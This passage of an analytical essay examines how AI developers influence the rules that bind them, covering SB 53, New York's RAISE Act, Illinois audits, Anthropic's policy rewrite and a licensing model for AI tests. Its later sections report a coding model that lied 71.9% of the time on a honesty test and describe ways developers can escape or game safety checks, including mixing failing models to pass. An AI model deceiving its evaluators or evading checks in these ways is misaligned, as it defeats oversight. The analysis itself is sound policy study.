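and the reform fails by 51 votes to 49. If a government imposed it anyway, the two hidden winners would discover their luck and a majority would then vote to keep it. This gives the opponents of a rule a good reason to ask for a temporary suspension, since people who would never vote for repeal may like the results once they see them.

### France, Germany and the 3% limit

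The EU's Stability and Growth Pact gave its largest members something close to a vote on their own punishment. In 1997, largely at Germany's insistence, EU governments agreed on procedures to keep budget deficits within 3% of GDP. A euro country that stayed above the limit might have to lodge a deposit of up to 0.5% of GDP, which would turn into a fine after two years.

France and Germany both exceeded the limit in 2002 and ran deficits of about 4% in 2003. That autumn, the European Commission recommended formal notices against both, the last step before sanctions. The finance ministers of the euro countries had to approve each notice by two-thirds of their weighted votes, and the accused country could not vote. In the vote on France, the other eleven governments held 60 votes, and 21 were enough to block the notice. Germany and Italy had 10 each, so together they needed only one more government.

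The notices failed on 25 November 2003, and the ministers suspended both procedures over the objections of Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain. The Commission sued. In July 2004 the European Court of Justice annulled the suspension because the ministers had departed from the procedure in the rules, but it didn't make them approve the notices. In 2005 the governments revised the pact to give countries longer deadlines and more grounds for leniency. Before the revision, a recession generally excused a deficit only if GDP fell by at least 2% in a year. Afterwards, any annual fall in GDP could excuse one, as could a long period of very slow growth.

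The breach came first and the amendment followed, as in Speaker Reed's House of Representatives. France and Germany didn't have to look for friendly legislators because they were legislators themselves.

### Operate first, legalise later

Uber had no vote on any city council, so it had to find another way to win a majority. In their 2017 article "Regulatory Entrepreneurship", Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry use the term for businesses like this, for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. Such a company often starts in a legal grey area or in plain breach of the law, grows until a ban would anger many voters, and then gets its customers to lobby for it.

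Uber started in San Francisco in 2010 as UberCab. That October, city and state regulators ordered it to stop. It dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating. In November 2012, the California Public Utilities Commission fined Uber, Lyft and SideCar $20,000 each. Ten months later, the commission created a new legal category for them, the "transportation network company", with its own requirements for insurance, background checks and vehicle inspections.

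When a city refused to change its rules, companies could turn to the state legislature. Austin required fingerprint checks of drivers, and in May 2016 its voters upheld the requirement by 56% to 44%, although Uber and Lyft had spent more than $8 million campaigning against it. Both companies stopped operating there within days. They returned a year later, after the Texas legislature passed a law that replaced all such city rules with weaker state ones.

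The licence example shows why a firm might break a rule that isn't worth breaking for its own sake. Suppose a year of open breach wins the firm so many loyal customers that its chance of repeal rises from one in ten to three in ten. The breach still loses 12.5 on average and the campaign still costs 60. With a three-in-four chance of escaping detection and a three-in-ten chance of repeal, the expected value of repeal is 0.75 × 0.3 × 900 = 202.5. The firm's expected gain is therefore 130, compared with 30 from lobbying while it obeys.

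Breaking a rule to get it changed only works if the breach is popular. Passengers could see that Uber was convenient, and few of them missed the taxi rules. Customers of an AI developer that skips its safety tests might like having the model sooner, but they are also exposed to the danger. Even Uber's success didn't last everywhere. It defeated a plan to limit its growth in New York in 2015, but the city passed a limit in 2018.

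### Washington against the states

American AI companies face a growing number of state laws and almost no federal ones. A federal statute that pre-empted, or overrode, state laws would let the companies run one campaign instead of many, as the Texas law did for Uber.

Congress has so far refused to pre-empt state AI rules. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year ban on such rules into President Trump's tax bill. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, objected that the ban would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. The Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Later that year, House Republican leaders tried to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass, Kleinman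 wrote in *The federal government is becoming an agent of AI chaos*.

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order instead. The order couldn't repeal state AI laws, but it created a Justice Department task force to sue states over them and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws it called "onerous". *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that both Republican and Democratic governors objected. By May 2026, the Commerce Department's review of state laws had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

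Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the state replaced the act on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled. The new version relies on notices, and the privacy group EPIC complains that it drops many safety and testing requirements. The suits may not have been decisive, because Governor Jared Polis already had doubts about the act when he signed it in 2024.

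Proposals in Congress have become less favourable to AI companies. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, a former congressman who campaigns for AI regulation, objected that the draft turned a minimum standard into a maximum. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which followed in the summer, would stop states from adding new duties for developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan proposed letting states keep any law stricter than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes when Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) published their *November 2026 US Tech Policy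 Roundup*.

### Money in the November elections

AI companies and investors also tried to influence who would sit in the next Congress. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, took money from donors including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which wants stricter rules, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, when Scripps News published *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

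| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |

The figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which reports that two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. The success rates are weak evidence of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats.

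The contested races are more informative, and they don't show that money decides elections. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary in June, although Public First had spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future had spent $8 million opposing him. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina. She lost, in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. In Florida, Leading the Future's network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor and then backed state AI rules that the network's donors oppose.

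The attack on Bores also caused problems for the donors. OpenAI's employees protested so strongly that Brockman withdrew a second planned donation of $25 million.

Stigler's theory assumes that voters aren't paying attention, but in 2026 they were. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites a poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Democrats, many of whom had campaigned against the technology companies, won both chambers. In Peltzman's terms, the public's anger meant that every favour to the industry would lose politicians more votes than before.

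The money may still not have been wasted. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56, and the president can veto whatever passes. A network that wants to prevent a federal law has to win at only one stage, while one that wants Congress to override state laws has to win at every stage. So the most likely result is that the state laws stay and Congress adds little, which neither network wants.

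### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has called for regulation more loudly than its rivals, so its proposal is useful evidence of what a developer wants when it helps write the law. After *Politico* obtained a copy of a draft bill, the company confirmed on 16 October that it had given the draft to congressional offices. The bill would require the largest developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to outside evaluation and report serious incidents. Critics compared it with the FRONTIER Act as introduced.

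| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a model | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
| Outside evaluators | Register with the government, which doesn't license them | Need a government licence |
| Power to write further rules | Almost none | Strong |
| State laws | Overrides rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Bars new duties in the same three areas |

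Under Anthropic's draft, the judge could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the risk would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that escaped its developer's control. No other federal agency could halt a model on its own authority, although Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026) notes that the draft preserves the government's powers under other laws.

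The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected the reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, argued that the draft would leave Americans less protected than existing law does, because state courts would lose their power to stop a dangerous model and the federal government would gain only a very limited power to do so. Bores pointed out that Anthropic had said in its June policy framework that Congress should override state law only if it passed measures at least as strong as the framework's. He thought the draft didn't meet this condition.

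These provisions look much like what Stigler would expect a company to seek, but distrust of the executive branch could also explain them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that in June the government had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, suggested that even someone who took safety seriously might not trust the executive branch with emergency powers. A judge protects a company from a careful regulator as well as from a vindictive president.

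Anthropic's draft framework doesn't fit the theory that large firms use regulation to burden small ones. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, nevertheless complained that it would reach far into Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups.

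Two days after the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded to opposition by promising to revise the wording on state laws, reconsider the thresholds and propose requirements for evaluators, including measures to stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator. *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026) reported that the company hadn't published a new version by 22 October. The company had also spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

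### Repairing a rule or escaping it

Some rules deserve to be changed, and the people subject to them are often the first to notice what is wrong. Romano Prodi, then president of the European Commission, called the Stability and Growth Pact "stupid" in October 2002 because it was so rigid. The old taxi rules closely resembled the entry controls that Stigler described. New York limited the number of cabs so tightly that by 2013 a permit to run one sold for more than $1 million. A regime that could never change would keep its mistakes and eventually give people good reason to defy it.

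The same question arises now that the EU has postponed part of its AI Act. The act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies asked for a two-year pause. The Commission proposed a delay that November, mainly because the technical standards telling companies how to comply weren't ready. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. It postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. It also tightened the act by adding a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery.

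Both explanations fit what has happened so far, because the standards were late and companies did lobby. Several kinds of evidence could help show whether a change to the rule fixes a problem with it or lets companies escape it.

One test is whether criticism of the rule came before the breach, and from people with nothing to gain. Criticism of the EU's Stability and Growth Pact passes this test, since economists had attacked its 3% deficit limit before France and Germany exceeded it.

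What replaces the old rule also matters. California gave Uber new duties on insurance and background checks, which suggests that the state was repairing its regulation, while Texas removed a rule that Austin's voters had just confirmed, which suggests that the change let Uber escape regulation.

People who revise a rule only to improve it should be willing to enforce the new version, so the best evidence of their motive is how they handle the next breach. France and Germany had both brought their deficits below 3% by 2006, but France exceeded the limit again from 2008 and received several extensions. In 2016 Jean-Claude Juncker, by then the Commission's president, said France had been treated leniently because it was France. By the end of 2025, the EU had never fined a government for running an excessive deficit. The revision may have improved the limit, but it did little to make the threat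 of fines credible.

The equivalent evidence for the AI Act will come in late 2027. If the standards are ready and the duties start on time, the delay was probably a repair to the law. A second postponement with the standards in place would be much harder to defend. Companies are already deciding whether to prepare, and those that spent money to meet the 2026 deadline have learned that waiting would have been cheaper.

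## What happens when developers write the rules that bind them?

Some AI laws let developers decide most of the rule's content and change it without anyone's approval, whereas a firm that wants a statute repealed has to persuade legislators. In 2023 OpenAI supported licensing for powerful models, which would have let an authority decide what counts as safe enough. The politics have changed since then, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks that developers publish and carry out.

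A self-written framework is a safety policy that a developer drafts and may amend. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring the largest developers to have one and follow it.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect at the start of 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, reproduces the text.

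SB 53 covers two sizes of company. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used for any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must have a framework. Smaller ones must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the law sets no fine for those that don't.

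The framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects related to catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control. The ten subjects include the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the resulting safeguards, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The law doesn't say how strong a safeguard must be. A developer that promises twelve weeks of outside testing has described its approach, but arguably so has one that promises to consider outside testing where appropriate.

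When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising the risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer may release the model even if the results are bad. If its framework calls for fewer assessments, the developer has less to report.

The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Catastrophic harm counts as such an incident, but the theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if somebody is hurt, and a model deceiving its developer counts only under certain conditions. It's therefore unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face, which caused no reported injuries.

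A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. It doesn't need anyone's approval and doesn't have to give the public advance notice. A developer could rewrite its framework on 1 March, release a model under the new terms on 2 March and publish the new framework and its justification on 31 March. The attorney general might argue that the old version bound the developer until it published the new one, but the text doesn't settle the point.

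A large developer violates the law if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially misleading statement about its risks or its compliance, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which gave the act its present form, copies much of SB 53, including the 30-day rule. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 was harsher. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that that version set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, and that the amendment cut both by 90%.

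New York requires somewhat more than California. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten subjects, and the deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules, including further reporting duties. The act also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement is closer to registration than to a licence, because the statement lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the act doesn't require the office to judge whether a model is safe. The penalty for operating without a current statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs.

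Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, adds an audit requirement. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must see unredacted documents and report whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework duties. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Illinois is the first state to require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A draft of California's SB 53 included annual audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the final law has none.

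| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Material changes to the framework | Published within 30 days | Published within 30 days | Published within 30 days |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Filing needed to operate | No | Yes, every two years | Yes, every year |
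| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Even an honest auditor in Illinois would hold a developer to its current framework. If the developer has cut its tests from twelve weeks to two, the auditor checks that it published the change and tested for two weeks.

### The cost of a breach and the cost of an amendment

Suppose a developer promises twelve weeks of tests in its framework and would earn $100 million by skipping them. If it skips them secretly, it has a one-in-four chance of getting caught, which would cost it $20 million in lost business plus the fine. If it amends the framework first, it pays no fine but loses $10 million of goodwill, because it has to justify the change publicly.

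| What the developer does | Expected gain with a $1 million fine | Expected gain with a $400 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests | 0 | 0 |
| Skips them secretly | $94.75 million | −$5 million |
| Amends the framework and skips them | $90 million | $90 million |

With a fine of $1 million, the developer does best by breaking its promise. (One skipped test might produce several violations, such as a false report as well as the breach, but it would take more than twenty to make amending the promise the better choice.) Once the fine passes $20 million, the developer does better to amend the promise, and raising the fine further makes no difference. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the cost of subverting the law sets the same kind of ceiling.

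The heavier fine still helps, because when the developer amends its rules openly, the public learns that it has dropped the tests. But the developer would resume testing only if amending the rules were more burdensome. If a new version took effect twelve weeks after publication, for instance, the developer could finish the tests in that time and would gain nothing by amending.

A heavy fine can also make a developer promise less. Suppose a promise of extra tests earns goodwill worth $3 million, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the developer will break it by accident and get caught. If the fine is $1 million, the expected cost is $100,000, so the developer makes the promise. If the fine is $50 million, the expected cost is $5 million, so the developer leaves the promise out. This wouldn't happen if the legislature set the tests itself.

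### Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each level required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, reports that Anthropic committed in that version to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, and that it substantially rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026.

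The new version dropped the pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

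The rewrite added things as well as removing them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) includes a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and a procedure for external review. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four later versions between 2 April and 8 July.

SB 53 had been in force for nearly two months by then, but it didn't prevent this. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Anthropic had published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to such policies, describes the compliance document as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic itself calls the Responsible Scaling Policy "our voluntary framework" in the April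 2026 version.

The rewrite therefore never tested SB 53's amendment rule, though it would almost certainly have complied, because Anthropic published the new policy and its reasons on the day the policy took effect, which is all the law requires. SB 53 does have some effect on voluntary policies, because it forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic had left the pledge in its policy but secretly ignored it, the attorney general might have had a case.

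None of this proves bad faith. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay from inside the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, also defends the change, saying in a remark quoted by Gallagher that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to that pressure, but a pledge is flawed if it makes a company reluctant to find danger.

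The pledge also resembles the old quorum practice in the House of Representatives, which lasted until it became a burden on the people who could change it. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once the policies became inconvenient. A pause by one company gives its rivals a lead, so to keep its pledge the company would probably have needed either similar promises from them or a law that bound them all.

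### Clauses about rivals

Some policies let a developer relax its safeguards without rewriting the policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is looser. It says that the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones.

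A developer that relaxes its requirements under such a clause is following its framework, so it commits no breach. It may not have made a "material modification" either, in which case the 30-day rule doesn't apply.

These clauses can let the least careful company set the standard. Suppose three developers each test for ten weeks and promise to stay stricter than any rival that relaxes, while a fourth tests for two. Each of the three may then drop to three weeks without breaking its promise. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should slow this down, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition holds. A conditional promise can also discourage the first company from relaxing, because it knows the others will follow and its lead won't last. But this deters only a company that has safeguards to relax and cares what its rivals do.

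### Disputes over what a framework means

A developer that writes its own rule is also the first to interpret it. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI replied that the rule's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. Outside critics Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler found the wording clear enough. No independent body could settle the question before the release.

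Google promises to re-evaluate a model after a material increase in performance. On 12 February it released an update of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later said that Google had run additional ones.

The clearest case is xAI, which in August 2025 published a policy against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test. It said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

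All three accounts come from a campaign group, and xAI's release came before SB 53 was in force. But they suggest that a developer may be able to do what it wants without breaching or amending its framework, if the wording is loose enough. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and a judge might do the same with a framework. Developers would then have a reason to write more clearly or to promise less.

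### Signatures in Brussels and Washington

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on providers of general-purpose models, including a duty to assess and reduce systemic risks from the most powerful models. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet these duties. A company that signs its safety chapter writes a safety framework, much as in California, but must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework and of each update within five business days.

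Meta refused to sign that month, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. Neither decision removed any duty under the act. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, and the Commission has said that it may ask such companies for more information. A company that refuses to sign loses a convenient way to prove compliance, which is a mild consequence, but it remains as exposed to the act's fines as before.

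President Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. Trump called it morally binding, according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary, has no statutory basis and cannot be enforced in court. Meta signed it after turning down the European code.

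A company that leaves the accord therefore breaks no law, whereas one that abandons the European code still has to satisfy the Commission. A company that falsely claims to keep an unenforceable promise can still face some legal risk, because consumer-protection law punishes deception. California's suit against OpenAI relies partly on this idea.

### The case for self-written frameworks

The fullest recent defence is *Trust but Verify* (2026), which Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven colleagues wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They describe a dilemma in which legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, but those who wait leave the public exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Because the companies hold much of the expertise, they design the safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them,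 and public bodies verify the companies' claims.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, argues for starting with mandated transparency when a technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. A statute that prescribed tests for chatbots in 2023 would have been little use against agents that break into other companies' servers. A developer can add a test for such agents as soon as its engineers see the need, but an amendment rule that slowed all changes to a developer's rules would also delay improvements like this.

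*Trust but Verify* calls SB 53 a first step and says that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller information about serious incidents. Verification under SB 53 does look weak, because the Office of Emergency Services receives reports and summaries but the law gives it no power to inspect a company or test a model.

Expertise is also hard to keep on the public side, because developers want to hire the people who know enough to check a framework. Since working on the project, one of the writers has moved to Anthropic and one of the advisers to OpenAI, although another writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services. These moves don't count against their argument.

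### The critics' case

Gallagher sees three gaps in these laws: weak minimum standards, no independent check on whether a developer followed its framework, and nothing to stop it from weakening the framework later. Illinois has since dealt with the second. She doubts that audits alone would help much. She thinks Anthropic designed its compliance framework to be easy to pass, so an auditor would probably find that Anthropic follows it. She contrasts this with financial auditing in the United States, where an expert private board, overseen by a federal regulator, writes the accounting standards that public companies must follow.

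*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, adds that SB 53 contains no emergency power. If a developer's own report showed that a catastrophe was imminent, the law wouldn't authorise any official to step in.

The critics are most persuasive about amendments. Engineers' expertise is a good reason to let developers design the tests, but a much weaker reason to let them drop a test without warning. The argument from evidence also depends on the frameworks being detailed. If companies keep their detailed promises in voluntary documents and give the state a framework with little detail, legislators will learn mainly that the companies complied with it.

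### What a developer can change alone

| Part of the regime | Can the developer change it alone? |
|---|---|
| Thresholds, tests and safeguards in its framework | Yes, if it publishes the change and a reason |
| Which of its policies serves as the framework | Yes |
| Timetable for sending the state summaries of internal risk assessments | In California, within reason. New York and Illinois must agree |
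| What it blacks out in published documents | Yes, on grounds listed in the law, if it keeps the originals for five years |
| Incident deadlines and the ban on misleading statements | No |
| The yearly audit in Illinois | No |
| Its signature on the EU Code of Practice | Yes, but its duties under the AI Act remain |
| Its participation in the White House accord | Yes |

The state laws specify what a developer must disclose but let it decide how safe to be. It can make a material cut to its testing at any time, as long as it discloses the cut within a month.

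A developer could probably use SB 53 to give up some of this freedom. The framework has to describe how the developer updates it, so a company could write in that no safeguard may be weakened without 90 days' public notice. Breaking that rule would count as failing to comply with its own framework, and the company couldn't lawfully delete the rule without giving the same notice. The fine would be at most $1 million per violation, so embarrassment would be the main deterrent. A developer that expects to need the freedom has little reason to give it up, especially while its rivals keep theirs.

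## Can a mandatory test be trusted when the developer influences what the tester sees?

A legislature could write the tests into law instead of leaving them to developers. A mandatory test can still mislead when everyone follows the procedure, because the developer chooses which system to submit and knows far more about it than the tester does. In some schemes, the developer also chooses and pays the tester.

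### A fee and a bet

Some unsafe models pass a test by luck. Suppose a developer pays 15 to take a test and earns 100 if its model passes. If the test wrongly passes 20% of unsafe models, the developer of an unsafe model earns 20 on average, which is more than the fee, so it takes the test. To deter that developer, the test must wrongly pass no more than 15% of unsafe models. If one fee covers five attempts, even a 5% error rate is too high, because the chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. But a very strict test will also deter the developer of a safe model if that model passes less than 15% of the time.

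Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* when a regulator can avoid both mistakes. In their model, the regulator can't look inside a provider's system and sees only evidence of how it behaves, such as whether an answer is right. Each provider has an evidence distribution, which is the probability of each result its system might produce. The rule classifies each distribution as compliant or non-compliant.

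- The **entry fee** is what a provider pays to enter the market.
- A **licence** is a schedule that sets the maximum price at which the provider may sell its service, depending on the evidence. The price can't exceed a fixed cap. The regulator offers several licences, and the provider picks one before the evidence comes in.
- **Obedience** means that no non-compliant provider can expect to earn more than the fee, whichever licence it picks.
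- **Feasibility** means that every compliant provider can find at least one licence that it expects to earn more than the fee.

If a scheme has both properties, non-compliant providers stay out because entering doesn't pay, and compliant ones come in.

One kind of licence works like a bet. Suppose the rule requires more than 70% accuracy, the fee is 15 and the cap is 250. The licence starts at 15, and the provider chooses a stake of 0.4. Each right answer then multiplies the licence by 1 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 1.12, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 1 + 0.4 × (0 − 0.7) = 0.72. For a model that is right exactly 70% of the time, the average multiplier is

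0.7 × 1.12 + 0.3 × 0.72 = 1,

so its provider can't expect to gain. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the average is 1.04, and the licence tends to grow.

| Right answers out of 100 | Value of the licence |
|---|---|
| 70 | 2 |
| 75 | 20 |
| 80 | 182 |
| 85 | 250 (the cap) |

A poor model may still get 80 answers right by luck, but the bet is set so that such luck doesn't pay on average.

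The scheme uses no fines. As Singh and colleagues point out, it relies on incentives and doesn't physically stop anyone from releasing a model. But someone still has to collect the fee and prevent providers from selling above the licensed price. A price limit also has little effect on a developer that gives its model away or would accept a loss to be first.

### Two failing models that pass together

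Singh and colleagues prove that a scheme can be both obedient and feasible if and only if the set of non-compliant evidence distributions is closed and convex. Closed means that the set includes its boundary. For example, if the rule requires more than 70% accuracy, a provider at exactly 70% is non-compliant, so the set is closed. Convex means that a random mixture of two non-compliant systems is always non-compliant.

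Many sensible rules fail the second condition. Suppose a rule requires more than 70% accuracy for each of two groups of people, and a provider has two models.

| | Accuracy for group 1 | Accuracy for group 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% | Fails |
| Model B | 60% | 95% | Fails |
| A or B, chosen by coin toss for each person | 77.5% | 77.5% | Passes |

A regulator can't admit the mixture without also making entry worthwhile for model A or model B. Whichever licence the mixture takes, its expected earnings are the average of what A and B would expect to earn with that licence. If A and B each expect no more than 15, the mixture can't expect more than 15 either.

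This problem doesn't arise when the non-compliant set is closed and convex, because a flat boundary separates any compliant provider from the whole set. The regulator can use that boundary to design a licence that pays more than the fee only on the compliant side.

Singh and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with a rule that fails the condition, and both have drawbacks. The regulator can ban every mixture of non-compliant systems. In the example, one non-compliant system could score 100% and 70%, and another 70% and 100%. Banning their mixtures means that a provider's two scores must add up to more than 170, an average above 85%. This excludes an honest provider that scores 80% for both groups, although it meets the original rule comfortably. The regulator can instead set a minimum for the average accuracy across groups. If it requires an average above 70%, it admits A and B, which both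 average 77.5%, and group 2 may get a model that is wrong 40% of the time.

### Evasion or compliance?

Singh and colleagues treat mixing as a way around the rule, because the provider hasn't improved either model. That judgement is too harsh for some mixtures. If the provider tosses a coin to choose the model for each person, members of both groups get the right answer 77.5% of the time, which is better than the rule requires. A regulator may dislike the coin toss for other reasons, for instance because two identical loan applicants can get different answers, but it would then need a rule against treating identical applicants differently.

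But most people would call it evasion if the provider tossed the coin once per customer, so that one hospital always got model A and another always got model B. The average accuracy across hospitals would still be 77.5% for each group, but at every hospital the model would be right only 60% of the time for one group of patients.

A regulator can tell these cases apart with a long test. In the theorem, the value of a licence depends on a single draw of evidence. If the regulator instead sees 1,000 answers for each group, a provider that tosses the coin for every answer will get about 775 right in both groups. A provider that tosses it only once will produce a record that looks like A's or B's, with about 600 right in one group. The regulator can pass the first provider and fail the second, and will rarely make a mistake unless a provider's accuracy is close to 70%. The theorem is most troubling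 where evidence is scarce, for example where each result takes weeks of an expert's time.

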